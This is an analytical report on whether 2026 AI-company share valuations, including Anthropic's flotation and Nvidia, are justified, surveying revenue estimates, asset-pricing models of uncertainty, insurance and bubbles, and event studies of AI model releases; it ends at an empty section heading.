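At its latest quarterly growth rate, Anthropic would reach $560 billion in less than a year and a half. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but it could slow a great deal and still average 52% a year. But Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research thinks the company needs much higher growth rates over the next two years to merit its valuation, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). His view makes sense if growth is about to drop sharply, if competition keeps margins low, or if Anthropic has to issue many more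 shares to pay for computing power, each of which is plausible.

The spending commitments are the main reason to worry about a plateau. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, about half of it within five years. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that $70 billion is due in the next 12 months. The $900.9 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

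If Anthropic's revenue grows 52% a year, it will total about $1.4 trillion over five years, and the $450 billion in commitments due in that time will take about a third of it. If revenue grows 52% for one year and then stops growing, the five-year total is about $517 billion, and the same commitments take 87% of it, before staff costs. Even if fast growth lasts three years and payments to shareholders start then, the company is worth about $780 billion, 48% less than the offer value. That estimate leaves out the cost of computing power ordered for demand that never arrived.

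Anthropic could easily survive a short delay. Ninety days of the commitments due this year come to about $17 billion, just over 1% of the offer value. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised money from the flotation.

### How much revenue the spending needs

All three valuations depend on what customers will eventually pay for AI, and analysts have tried to estimate how much that would have to be to justify the construction. According to Croucher, the European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's largest technology companies will spend a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives similar figures, with spending of $777 billion in 2026 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030. Analysts on average therefore already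 expect hyperscaler spending to stop growing after 2027, which fits the modest growth implied by Nvidia's price. Few of them would be surprised if spending levelled off in 2028, but they would be surprised if it fell.

Goldman Sachs made one of the more detailed estimates of the revenue required. Zhang reports that it found six companies would need $1.42 trillion in revenue over 2028–30, or about $473 billion a year, to earn a 15% after-tax return on the $1.73 trillion they plan to spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. Goldman assumed that a data centre costs $42 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, with 70% going on computing equipment that lasts five years and the rest on land and buildings that last 15.

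The 15% return is less strict than it sounds because Goldman measured yearly profit against average annual spending of about $863 billion, not the two-year total of $1.73 trillion. The required profit is then about $130 billion a year, or 7.5% of the total. An investor who wants 15% on the full $1.73 trillion needs what Goldman lists as a 30% return, which raises the required revenue to $1.89 trillion. Since the equipment loses value over time, a fair figure probably lies between the two.

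David Cahn (2026) uses a simpler rule in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He doubles Nvidia's yearly data-centre revenue to include buildings and other equipment, then doubles the result because cloud companies and AI developers need a profit margin. In July, this meant customers would have to pay $1.5 trillion over the lifetime of a single year's investment. Nvidia's latest quarter raises that to $1.7 trillion. If the full $5.5 trillion is doubled to allow for the same profit margin, customers would have to pay $11 trillion over the life of the equipment.

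A yearly figure is easier to compare with actual sales. On Goldman's assumptions about asset lifetimes and running costs, $5.5 trillion of data centres would cost about $1 trillion a year in depreciation, electricity and staff. Earning a 10% return after tax at 20% would require revenue of about $1.7 trillion a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because it treats all the spending as AI spending and applies the 10% return to the full original cost every year, even as the data centres depreciate.

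Some published estimates are higher still. In 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated that yearly data-centre investment of about $500 billion would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030, and that the industry would fall $800 billion short, according to Tom's Hardware. That is four dollars of revenue for each dollar of investment, compared with Cahn's two. At Bain's ratio, the $1.2 trillion of investment that analysts now expect for 2030 would need $4.8 trillion of yearly revenue. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) gives a higher figure, $6 trillion. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different amounts of building and assume different margins, so a large estimate on its own is weak evidence of whether the investment will pay off.

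Actual revenue is far below all of them. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* roughly estimates that companies earned $40–60 billion directly from AI in 2025, when they invested about $300 billion in it. Revenue would have to grow 8- to 12-fold to reach Goldman's $473 billion a year, and about 28- to 42-fold to reach $1.7 trillion. These multiples are somewhat too high, because direct revenue excludes what Google and Meta gain when AI improves their advertising.

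Anthropic's growth makes a 12-fold increase more plausible, since its revenue rose that much in one year and now runs at $68 billion a year on its own. Data centres already in use also appear to earn good returns. Morgan Stanley estimates that a cloud company renting out Nvidia's chips can earn about $23 billion a year for each gigawatt, roughly twice the $11.6 billion needed for Goldman's 15% return. But today's rents reflect a shortage of computing power, and they would probably fall if construction outpaced demand.

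Goldman also points to contracts in which, by the middle of 2026, customers had promised Amazon, Microsoft and Google $1.69 trillion for cloud services they had not yet received. Goldman calculates that the three companies need $1 trillion of revenue in 2028–30 to earn 15% on their spending for 2026–27, which is 59% of the promised sum. This is reassuring only if the customers can pay, and some of the largest are AI developers. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 times its current yearly revenue. A contract with a developer moves the risk of a revenue shortfall from the cloud company to the developer, but the risk returns to the cloud company if the developer fails.

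### The case that prices are modest

Many investors judge shares by the forward price-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the profit per share expected over the next year. By this measure the largest technology companies looked quite cheap in 2026. In April Mike Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, put the seven largest at about 24 times forward earnings. Makers of everyday consumer goods traded at 22 times, although analysts expected their profits to grow less than a third as fast (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI trade is over*). Nvidia's ratio had fallen from the low 30s to about 20, because its profits kept rising while its share price stood still.

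The ratio can be converted into a growth rate. If companies paid out all their profit, a ratio of 24 would mean that next year's payment is 4.2% of the price. At a discount rate of 10%, that implies growth of 5.8% a year forever, compared with 5.5% for the consumer-goods companies. Investors were paying for only slightly more long-run growth from the technology companies, despite the large difference in near-term prospects.

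Nvidia's ratio was probably lower by November. If its profit over the next year is $392 billion, as in the example above, even its peak value of $5.7 trillion is about 15 times that profit. Its shares then fell 23% in the week to 20 November, before partly recovering when the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive.

Actual profits also support the optimists. Croucher notes that even the European Central Bank, which is worried about the boom, accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies said during the November fall that there was no compelling evidence yet that AI spending had peaked. If share prices fall while profits meet forecasts, the shares become cheaper relative to those forecasts.

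### What the profit forecasts assume

The forward ratio can mislead because its denominator is also a forecast, and for AI companies that forecast depends on a great deal of spending by other AI companies. Goldman estimated in April that investment in AI infrastructure would produce about 40% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2026. A low ratio shows that investors are paying little for growth beyond next year, but next year's profits could still fall short of the forecast.

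Accounting rules make profits look better while investment is rising. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips from Nvidia. Nvidia immediately records about $56 of that as profit, while the cloud company spreads the cost over the chips' five-year life, at $20 a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $36 before any customer has paid for AI. Over the five years, the purchase reduces their combined profit by $44, which only revenue from customers can make up. The immediate gains outweigh the delayed costs while spending grows rapidly. Once spending levels off, those gains stop growing but the yearly expense keeps rising, so total profit growth slows even if every data centre is in use.

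Some of the demand also depends on money from the sellers, because chipmakers often finance their customers' purchases. The European Central Bank thinks such deals inflate the revenues expected at both the chipmaker and the customer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Boris Vujčić, the bank's vice-president, wrote that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." Alphabet and Amazon have also reported income from marking up their stakes in Anthropic, so part of their profit depends on what investors think Anthropic is worth.

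Wood reported that investors feared Nvidia would stop backing the younger cloud companies that buy its chips. Croucher reports that Nvidia has since promised to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Wood thinks the most speculative demand for computing power could disappear if Nvidia withdraws its backing, making computing cheaper for everyone else. That would help AI developers and hurt chipmakers, whose low price-to-earnings ratios depend on that demand continuing. At its peak value of $5.7 trillion, Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio is about 15 if next year's profit is $392 billion, and about 45 if profit returns to its rate of a year ago.

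## Whether high AI valuations are a forecast, a hedge or a bubble

The growth rate implied by a share price shows how much growth would justify that price, but not why buyers pay it. They may have made a sober forecast of profits. They may be paying a premium because nobody knows how productive AI will become, or because AI shares would do well if AI took away their other income. Or they may hope to resell at a higher price. All of these reasons can contribute to the price of a single share, and they imply falls of very different sizes if AI slows.

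If a stock's price is only a forecast, a slowdown lowers it by the drop in the present value of the cash investors expect, so a lasting plateau lowers it far more than a 90-day pause. Careful forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so people who buy at such prices should earn ordinary returns on average. If the price fell far more than any reasonable cut to the profit forecast could explain, that would suggest something else had been supporting it.

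### A premium for uncertainty

Uncertainty about how fast a company will grow can make its shares more valuable. Suppose a company will make a single payment to shareholders in ten years. If it grows 10% a year, each $1 of today's business becomes $2.59. If it has an equal chance of growing 0% or 20% a year, each $1 becomes either $1 or $6.19, which averages $3.60. The average growth rate is the same, but the expected payment is 39% larger. If investors then learned that growth would be exactly 10%, the share price would fall 28%, even though the average growth rate they expected had not changed.

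Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, combined this effect with a change in who bears the risk. Their model produces a boom and a bust without any irrational investors:

1. A new technology arrives, and nobody knows how much it would raise productivity. The best guess is no gain at all, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.
2. A few small companies use the technology, and everyone learns from their results. The rest of the economy waits, because switching is irreversible and costs 10% of its capital.
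3. While these companies are small, their failure would barely affect anyone's total wealth. Investors therefore ask for little extra return, and the uncertainty raises the share price as in the example above.
4. Good results raise expected profits, and the shares climb. The same results make it likelier that the whole economy will adopt the technology, in which case everybody's wealth will depend on how productive it really is.
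5. Investors can no longer avoid this risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return. The discount rate rises, and eventually this outweighs the good news about profits.

In the model, the logarithm of the small companies' price includes the variance of the productivity gain multiplied by a coefficient. That coefficient is ½ if the economy narrowly decides against adoption and ½(1 − 2γ) if it narrowly decides in favour, where γ measures how much people dislike risk. With the paper's γ of 4, the second coefficient is −3.5, so uncertainty lowers the price under adoption by much more than it raises the price without it.

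Prices in this model fall because the technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, of which about 2% ended in wide adoption. In those, the small companies' ratio of market value to book value fell by an average of 2.9 from its peak, usually over several years. In the rest, it drifted down only slightly. Investors in the model never expect a bust, and the pattern is visible only in hindsight, among the technologies that were widely adopted.

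The internet boom fits Pástor and Veronesi's model fairly well. Between 1997 and mid-2002, the beta of the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, meaning how much it tends to move when the rest of the market moves 1%, rose from 1.0 to 2.0. American productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004. Railway shares before the American Civil War show a similar pattern, with a low around 1857. But Pástor and Veronesi cannot observe when wide adoption became certain, so they infer the date partly from the same peaks in beta and volatility that the model is supposed to explain. A bursting bubble could also produce those peaks.

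In the model, the effect of an AI slowdown on share prices depends on how likely wide adoption is. While wide adoption is still doubtful, disappointing progress lowers AI shares because it cuts expected profits. Once adoption is nearly certain, disappointing progress can raise them because it makes the economy less dependent on an uncertain technology. Shares in the rest of the economy rise in both cases, at least with the paper's baseline numbers.

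The model assumes that the innovating companies are negligible beside the old economy, which fits AI badly because AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500. Most shareholders already have a large part of their wealth exposed to these companies' risk, so by the model's logic much of the premium for uncertainty should have gone. The model is more useful on speed, since it shows stock prices rising and falling more steeply when the decision about adoption comes after six years instead of eight, because people have had less time to learn. A deliberate slowdown might therefore make the boom and bust gentler, if people used the extra time to find out what AI can do.

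### Insurance against losing one's income to AI

Someone who fears that AI will cut their earnings can buy AI shares, which should do well in that case. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, bases a pricing model on this motive in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026).

In the model, a typical household can buy AI shares, which pay 15% of all dividends, and other shares, which pay the rest. Each year there is a small chance of a "negative singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Total dividends also rise, and AI shares now pay 32% of them. Dividends from AI shares therefore more than triple, while other dividends rise by a fifth.

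An extra dollar is worth more to the household when it is poorer. In the model, that value is consumption to the power of −4, so after a 25% fall in consumption each extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much (0.75⁻⁴). AI shares pay the most when the household most needs the money, so it accepts a lower average return on them, much as homeowners buy fire insurance even though it will probably cost them more than it pays.

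A stake in the companies that gain most from the singularity would be better insurance, but households can't buy one. Founders and early investors hold much of that equity, and some of the companies do not exist yet. Households therefore buy public AI shares as an imperfect substitute, which adds a premium to the price. If they could buy the private equity too, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's flotation made a little of that equity available to them, so on this theory it should have slightly reduced the premium on AI shares that already traded.

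The size of the premium depends on how likely the event is. These are Chen's ratios of share price to yearly dividend, assuming that the singularity never causes human extinction:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI shares double that of other shares. Extinction risk shrinks this premium, because investors can't benefit from insurance if they are dead. If a fifth of singularities ended in extinction, the ratios at 1% would be 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for other shares. The paper also gives a short formula, which produces ratios of about 76 and 13 at 1%. This is a poor approximation because it assumes that AI shares would keep the same price-dividend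 ratio after a singularity, when AI's share of dividends would have less room to grow. The figures in the table come from an exact calculation.

Chen does not model a slowdown, but the table can be used to estimate the effect of one. Suppose a capability plateau halves the yearly chance of a singularity from 1% to 0.5% and leaves today's dividends and their ordinary growth unchanged. AI shares would fall 42%, other shares 17% and the whole market 23%. Part of the fall in AI shares reflects a change in forecast, since their holders lose some chance of a windfall. But if a dollar after the singularity were worth no more to investors than a dollar before it, the same news would lower AI shares by only about 10%. Most of the fall therefore comes from their lower value as insurance, so AI shares can drop sharply even if every company meets its profit forecasts.

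A pause matters much less here too. If a pause ruled out a singularity for one year and the chance then returned to 1%, AI shares would fall by about 6%.

These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates, because they depend on assumed values for risk aversion and the damage to households. The paper's evidence is also thin. Chen notes that the Nasdaq has gained roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth explains some of that. A more direct test would be whether people with threatened jobs buy more AI shares, and the paper has no data showing that they do.

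AI agents also wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline of about a page and a half. Chen admits in the preface that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. The proposition, that households unable to insure themselves may prefer to block AI development even when the gains outweigh the losses, holds only if extinction risk is left out. The error does not affect the prices in the table, and solving the paper's pricing equation reproduces the 26.5.

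It is also uncertain how AI would affect companies outside the AI industry. If these companies suffered along with households, their shares would be worse insurance than Chen assumes, and AI shares would deserve a larger premium. In the spring of 2026 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked its panel of finance professors whether an AI productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. According to the centre's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, weighted by confidence. One panellist, Anil Kashyap, thought there were too many scenarios to quantify the effect, and doubted that large organisations could change as quickly as the pessimists feared.

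### What a bubble would add

Buyers who pay extra because they hope to resell at a higher price are not necessarily making a mistake. The review *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Zen Chen, 2026) uses the standard model, in which the price is the sum of a fundamental part and a bubble part. Investors will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to grow at the return they require. If they require 10% a year and the bubble has a one-in-five chance of bursting each year, it must grow 37.5% in every year that it survives (1.10/0.8 = 1.375). The price therefore has to move further from fundamentals for as long as the bubble lasts.

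Suppose $70 of a $100 share price is the present value of expected cash flows, and the other $30 is a bubble that exists because buyers hope to resell at a higher price. News of a slowdown lowers the value of the cash flows by 10%, to $63. The share falls 37% if the news also ends buyers' hope of resale, but only 7% if they stay hopeful. The bubble might also burst without a slowdown, perhaps because interest rates rise or buyers run out of money.

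| Explanation of the price | AI shares if AI slows | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of profits | Fall in line with expected cash | Mixed; software companies that AI threatens may gain |
| Premium for uncertainty | Fall while wide adoption is doubtful, may rise once it is nearly certain | Rise |
| Insurance | Fall even if ordinary profits hold | Fall, but by less |
| Bubble | May fall much further than expected cash | No clear prediction |

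The uncertainty and insurance models have different implications for how an AI slowdown would affect other shares. In Pástor and Veronesi's uncertainty model, wide adoption makes the whole economy riskier, so a setback for AI helps other shares. In Andrew Chen's insurance model, fear of a singularity makes households want to save more in any form, so when the fear fades they want fewer shares of every kind. A slowdown that lifted the rest of the market would therefore count against the insurance explanation, though other shares could also rise simply because investors moved money into them from AI shares.

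*Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) reports research that found a correction could be severe whether valuations are rational or speculative.

### Why bubbles are hard to prove

Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, is the best-known sceptic of bubbles. In *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By this definition, a price rise that ends in a crash is a bubble only if the crash was predictable. In a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, Fama said that "most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight", because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others.

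Fama's deeper objection is that nobody can test for mispricing without also testing a model of the right price. Anyone who says a price is too high relies on such a model, including an assumption about the return investors normally require for the risk. If the price and the model disagree, either the market or the model may be wrong. Fama called this the "joint hypothesis problem" when speaking to Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*. A common example is the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on its beta. If shares with the same beta earn different returns on average, Institutional Investor explains, nobody can tell from the data whether investors are misjudging the shares or the model has left out a risk they care about.

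In Andrew Chen's model, an AI share that costs twice as many years of dividends as other shares may be correctly priced, because investors value it partly as insurance. In a model without that motive, much of the same price would count as a bubble. In October 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that share prices implied implausibly high long-run dividend growth, though less than in past bubbles, according to CEIBS's *AI Bubble*. The implied growth would be lower if investors accepted a lower return, as they might on shares they hold as insurance.

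### What happens after steep rises

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) took up Fama's challenge to predict a decline. They searched American records since 1928 and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases, the shares fell by at least 40% within the next two years, which the study defines as a crash.

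Fama was right about average returns, since these industries did about as well as the market over the two years after their steep rise. But that average combines industries that crashed, which lost 42% over the two years, with others that gained 46%.

Crashes were much more predictable. An industry had about a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period. That chance was 20% after a rise of 50% relative to the market, 53% after a rise of 100%, and 80% after a rise of 150%. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar pattern abroad, where 53 of 107 steep rises ended in a crash.

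Even a correct warning was hard to profit from. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices gained another 30% after the rise first met the study's definition, and peaked about half a year later. The whole market also tended to fall in these cases, losing an average of 13% over the two years.

Crashes were also more common when volatility had increased, when the rise had accelerated, when newer companies had outperformed older ones, and when companies had issued many new shares. In the American data, sales growth did not distinguish the rises that crashed from those that continued. That weakens a common defence of AI shares, that companies such as Nvidia have real and fast-growing revenue.

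The evidence covers only forty cases, and many of them are related. Four of the industries, for example, were part of the late-1990s technology boom. The percentages also apply only to industries that have doubled relative to the market, so they are a poor guide to the S&P 500 as a whole or to an AI company whose shares have risen more slowly. Greenwood and colleagues accept that a higher risk of a crash does not prove irrationality, since investors may sensibly raise their valuations on good news until the news disappoints them.

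### A verdict for each part of the industry

Wang and Chen try to get around the joint hypothesis problem by combining several kinds of evidence. In their method, an analyst measures how much each company depends on AI, estimates the value of its future cash flows, looks for explosive price patterns, tracks hype and share issuance, and checks whether the spending on data centres can pay for itself.

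An estimate of future cash gives a value to compare with the actual price. A growing gap between the two is a warning, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the estimate, as the earlier range of values for Nvidia shows.

The tests for explosive prices do not need an estimate of value. They fit an equation in which the change in a price depends on its previous level:

Change in price = α + β × previous price + other terms

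For an ordinary share, β is about zero or slightly negative. (This β is not the beta that measures how a share moves with the market.) If β is clearly positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets, as it should in a bubble. But explosive profits, such as Nvidia's, could also make β positive. Wang and Chen therefore suggest testing the price-to-revenue ratio as well as the price.

The paper concludes that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". It identifies the most bubble-like features in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. The valuations of the largest listed infrastructure companies have more support from actual revenue and high margins. This is a reasonable reading of the existing research, but it is a judgement, because the paper proposes its tests without running them. If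 it is right, a slowdown would most hurt companies that rely on investors for new money, and a bubble in those companies could still hurt the chipmakers that sell to them.

### What forecasters expect, and how they have done

Worry about AI shares was widespread by November 2026. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk in November* (2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey named an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe danger. Owen's *What the Fed's AI risk survey means for investors* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey mentioned AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. These percentages measure how many respondents named the risk, not how likely they thought it was. A fund manager can name a bubble as the biggest tail risk, think it unlikely, and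 keep the shares.

Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian said in January that AI was "not yet" in a bubble, but by November put the probability at 70%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. A major reason was the amount of new shares companies were selling, which is one of the warning signs Greenwood and colleagues identified. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion in its flotation in June, Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion from new shares in the same month, and Anthropic followed in November. Companies have an incentive to sell shares when they think the price is high, but they also sell them when they have good uses for the money, and AI companies have a lot to build.

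The research firm Capital Economics went further in February and forecast that the bubble would burst in 2027, partly because shares in small and defensive companies had begun to outperform, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*. Lichtenberg also notes that similar shifts have often happened without a crash. In June the firm forecast that a last surge would take the S&P 500 to 8,250 by the end of 2026, followed by a 21% fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*. In the same week, JPMorgan raised its target for the end of 2026 to only 7,800 and predicted no such collapse, though it warned of a possible flash crash. The November correction came when Capital Economics had expected the surge.

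Earlier warnings about high valuations have been poorly timed. In December 2024, Vanguard's chief economist wrote in Fortune that American shares were about 45% above the top of their fair range. In August 2025, a record 91% of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey called American shares overvalued, according to Money's *Are U.S. Stocks Overvalued?*. The S&P 500 then rose 15%, from about 6,412 to roughly 7,370 by late June 2026. The warnings may still prove right about value, but even if the index does fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027, it will be slightly higher than at the time of the survey.

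## How shares respond to news of AI progress

If share prices depend on AI progress, they should move when investors learn something new about it. Economists have tested this with releases of new models, records of how much AI people use, and newspaper stories. Shares in companies with more to gain from AI have tended to do better when the news is good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Good news about AI can also lower share prices, as it did for software companies in February 2026.

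### How an event study works

An event study measures how prices moved around dated news, compared with what they would normally have done. It has four steps:

1. Choose dates on which news arrived, such as the releases of major AI models.
2. Use earlier data to estimate how each share usually moves with the market.
3. Subtract the return this predicts from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
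4. Add up the abnormal returns over a window of days around each date, and average the totals over all the dates.

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a release and the share rises 3%, its abnormal return is 1.5%.

The method works best with hundreds of events, and there have been only a few dozen for AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, identified 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading developers released major models. They studied government bonds, but their precautions apply equally to shares. For example, they repeated the calculation with random dates from the same calendar years. If random dates often produce moves as large as the real ones, the result could easily be due to chance.

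Share prices around an AI release also respond to other news, including other releases. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so no method can cleanly separate their effects. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses 47 releases from less than three years, with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, so an average trading day in that period fell into about two windows. The paper's regression allows for this overlap, but only by assuming that the effects of different releases add up.

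The timing of the response is also uncertain. Prices may move before a model's release, since some outsiders try it early, but they can also move days afterwards. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's record one-day loss of $589 billion in market value came a week later. A two-day window around the release would miss that loss, while a longer window would include it along with more unrelated news.

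The hardest problem with event studies is that investors expect most releases. Suppose a chipmaker's share is worth $110 if the next big model is good and $90 if it disappoints, and investors put the chance of a good one at 80%. The share trades at $106 before the release. A good model lifts it by less than 4%, while a disappointing one lowers it by 15%. Event studies from years in which most models were good may therefore greatly understate how far bad news would lower share prices.

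The record contains almost no bad news about AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi classed an AI release as bad if forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI later. But even these releases made forecasters somewhat more optimistic, on average, on other questions about what AI would be able to do.

Share prices respond to changes in both profit forecasts and the discount rate. Andrews and Farboodi used government bonds to isolate the effect of the discount rate, because the payments on those bonds are fixed.

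### AI use and share returns

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on shares. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that models read and write. OpenRouter handles about 2% of all tokens worldwide, and its weekly total grew from 11.4 billion to 15.6 trillion over the period.

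Borri and colleagues combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one index, which they call the AI factor. It is high in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. For each listed American company, they then fitted this equation to the previous 13 weeks:

Share return = α + β × AI factor + b × market return + error

The coefficient β is the company's exposure to AI. If it is positive, then in weeks when AI use jumps, the share tends to do better than the market's movement would predict. Thirteen weeks of data are very few for estimating three numbers, so the estimated exposure of any single company is unreliable. The study mostly avoids this problem by comparing large groups of companies.

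Each week for 108 weeks, from March 2024 to March 2026, Borri and colleagues sorted companies by exposure into five groups of about 680 and recorded each group's return over the following week, giving larger companies more weight. The most exposed fifth beat the least exposed fifth by an average of 0.604% a week. That compounds to about 37% a year, before the considerable cost of trading every week. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.0% a week, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

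| Version of the comparison | Most exposed minus least exposed, per week |
|---|---|
| Main result | 0.604% |
| Adjusted for five standard factors and momentum | 0.526% |
| Leaving out weeks with a frontier model release | 0.343% |
| Exposure estimated after allowing for semiconductor shares | 0.350% |
| Every company counted equally | 0.293% |
| Exposure to use of closed models only | 0.516% |
| Exposure to use of open-weight models only | 0.230%, not significant |
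| Developed markets abroad | 0.100% |
| Emerging markets | 0.050%, not significant |

The adjustment in the second row removes the returns that companies of similar size, price, profitability, investment rate and recent performance would have earned anyway. Recent performance matters because shares that have done well tend to keep doing well, an effect called momentum, and the most exposed companies had already done better over the previous year.

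More than half of the adjusted gap comes from the least exposed fifth of companies, which earned 0.31% a week less than the standard factors predict. The most exposed fifth earned 0.22% a week more than predicted, but only the shortfall is significant at the 5% level. The result is therefore at least as much about companies that did badly while AI spread as about companies that did well.

Borri and colleagues also ran an event study of 29 releases by five frontier developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI). From the day of a release to five trading days later, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. The gap was about 0.7% and not significant after adjusting for the five factors. Adjusting for momentum as well made it 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the gap was 1.0%, or about 0.3% after both adjustments.

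The gap averaged 1.7% but varied a lot between releases, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. With that much variation, the most exposed companies would lag behind after roughly one frontier release in four. One day's market reaction to one model is therefore very weak evidence about what investors think of AI.

### A reward for risk, or a run of good surprises

Borri and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that investors demand a higher average return for holding exposed shares because of the risk that they do badly when AI progress falls short of expectations. The other is that AI kept doing better than investors expected between 2024 and 2026, so investors repeatedly raised their profit forecasts for companies that benefit from AI and cut them for companies that AI displaces.

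These explanations have different implications when AI progresses exactly as expected. If the gap is a reward for risk, exposed shares should keep returning more than others on average. If it came from good surprises, it should disappear once the surprises stop, even if AI is still improving quickly. Under both explanations, exposed shares should do worse than others when AI falls short of expectations. After that, they should go back to returning more on average if the gap is a reward for risk, but investors would have no reason to expect a new run of good surprises.

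The timing of the gains supports surprises as an explanation, since exposed companies gained most in weeks with frontier releases. If the 29 releases fell in about 25 different weeks, the gap averaged around 1.5% in those weeks, which together produced more than half of the total. The gap still averaged 0.343% in the other weeks, which Borri and colleagues take as evidence that release news is not the whole explanation. Surprises could still explain the gap in those weeks, because investors also learn about AI from company results, reports of new contracts and using AI in their own work.

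The size of the gap is a stronger argument that surprises caused most of it. Investors have usually earned about five percentage points a year more for holding shares instead of safe bonds, so 37% a year would be an extraordinary reward for one kind of risk. Part of the gap may well be a reward for risk, but it is hard to believe that most of it is.

In Andrew Chen's insurance model, investors accept a lower return on AI shares because those shares pay off when AI harms households. A reward for risk would also conflict with this model, but a run of good surprises would fit it, since good news can raise the price of a share even if its normal return is low.

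If surprises explain most of the gap, investors had assumed too little AI progress in 2024 and 2025. This supports the premise that expected profits depend on AI, but it does not show that shares are now priced for too much progress. After several surprises, investors may have raised their forecasts by about the right amount or by too much.

The study's estimated exposures almost certainly overstate how differently a slowdown would affect the most and least exposed companies. They imply that in a week when AI use grows one standard deviation less than usual, shares in the most exposed companies would fall about 6% relative to shares in the least exposed. Sorting companies by a noisy estimate puts those with the largest errors in the top and bottom groups, so the groups look more different than they are.

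The study also does not estimate how far the whole market would fall. Its equation removes the market's return before measuring exposure. Because AI companies are now a large part of the market, some of the effect of AI on chipmakers and cloud companies is counted as part of the market's return. This may be why high-technology companies have an average exposure near zero, and why the chipmaker AMD has one of the most negative exposures in the S&P 500. The advertising-software company AppLovin has the highest exposure and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest.

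The AI factor measures use, which can keep growing after models stop improving, so the results apply more directly to slower adoption than to a capability plateau. The gap was larger for closed models than for open-weight ones, which suggests that investors care about the most advanced models, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

Borri and colleagues caution that their sample covers an early and fast-moving phase in the spread of AI, and that OpenRouter's customers probably include too many developers and other sophisticated users. The share data also end in March 2026, long before the autumn's market falls, which included a 5.28% drop in the Nasdaq on 20 November, according to Digital Journal's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). A sample that included a large AI setback might produce a much smaller gap.

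### Who makes the progress, and who uses it

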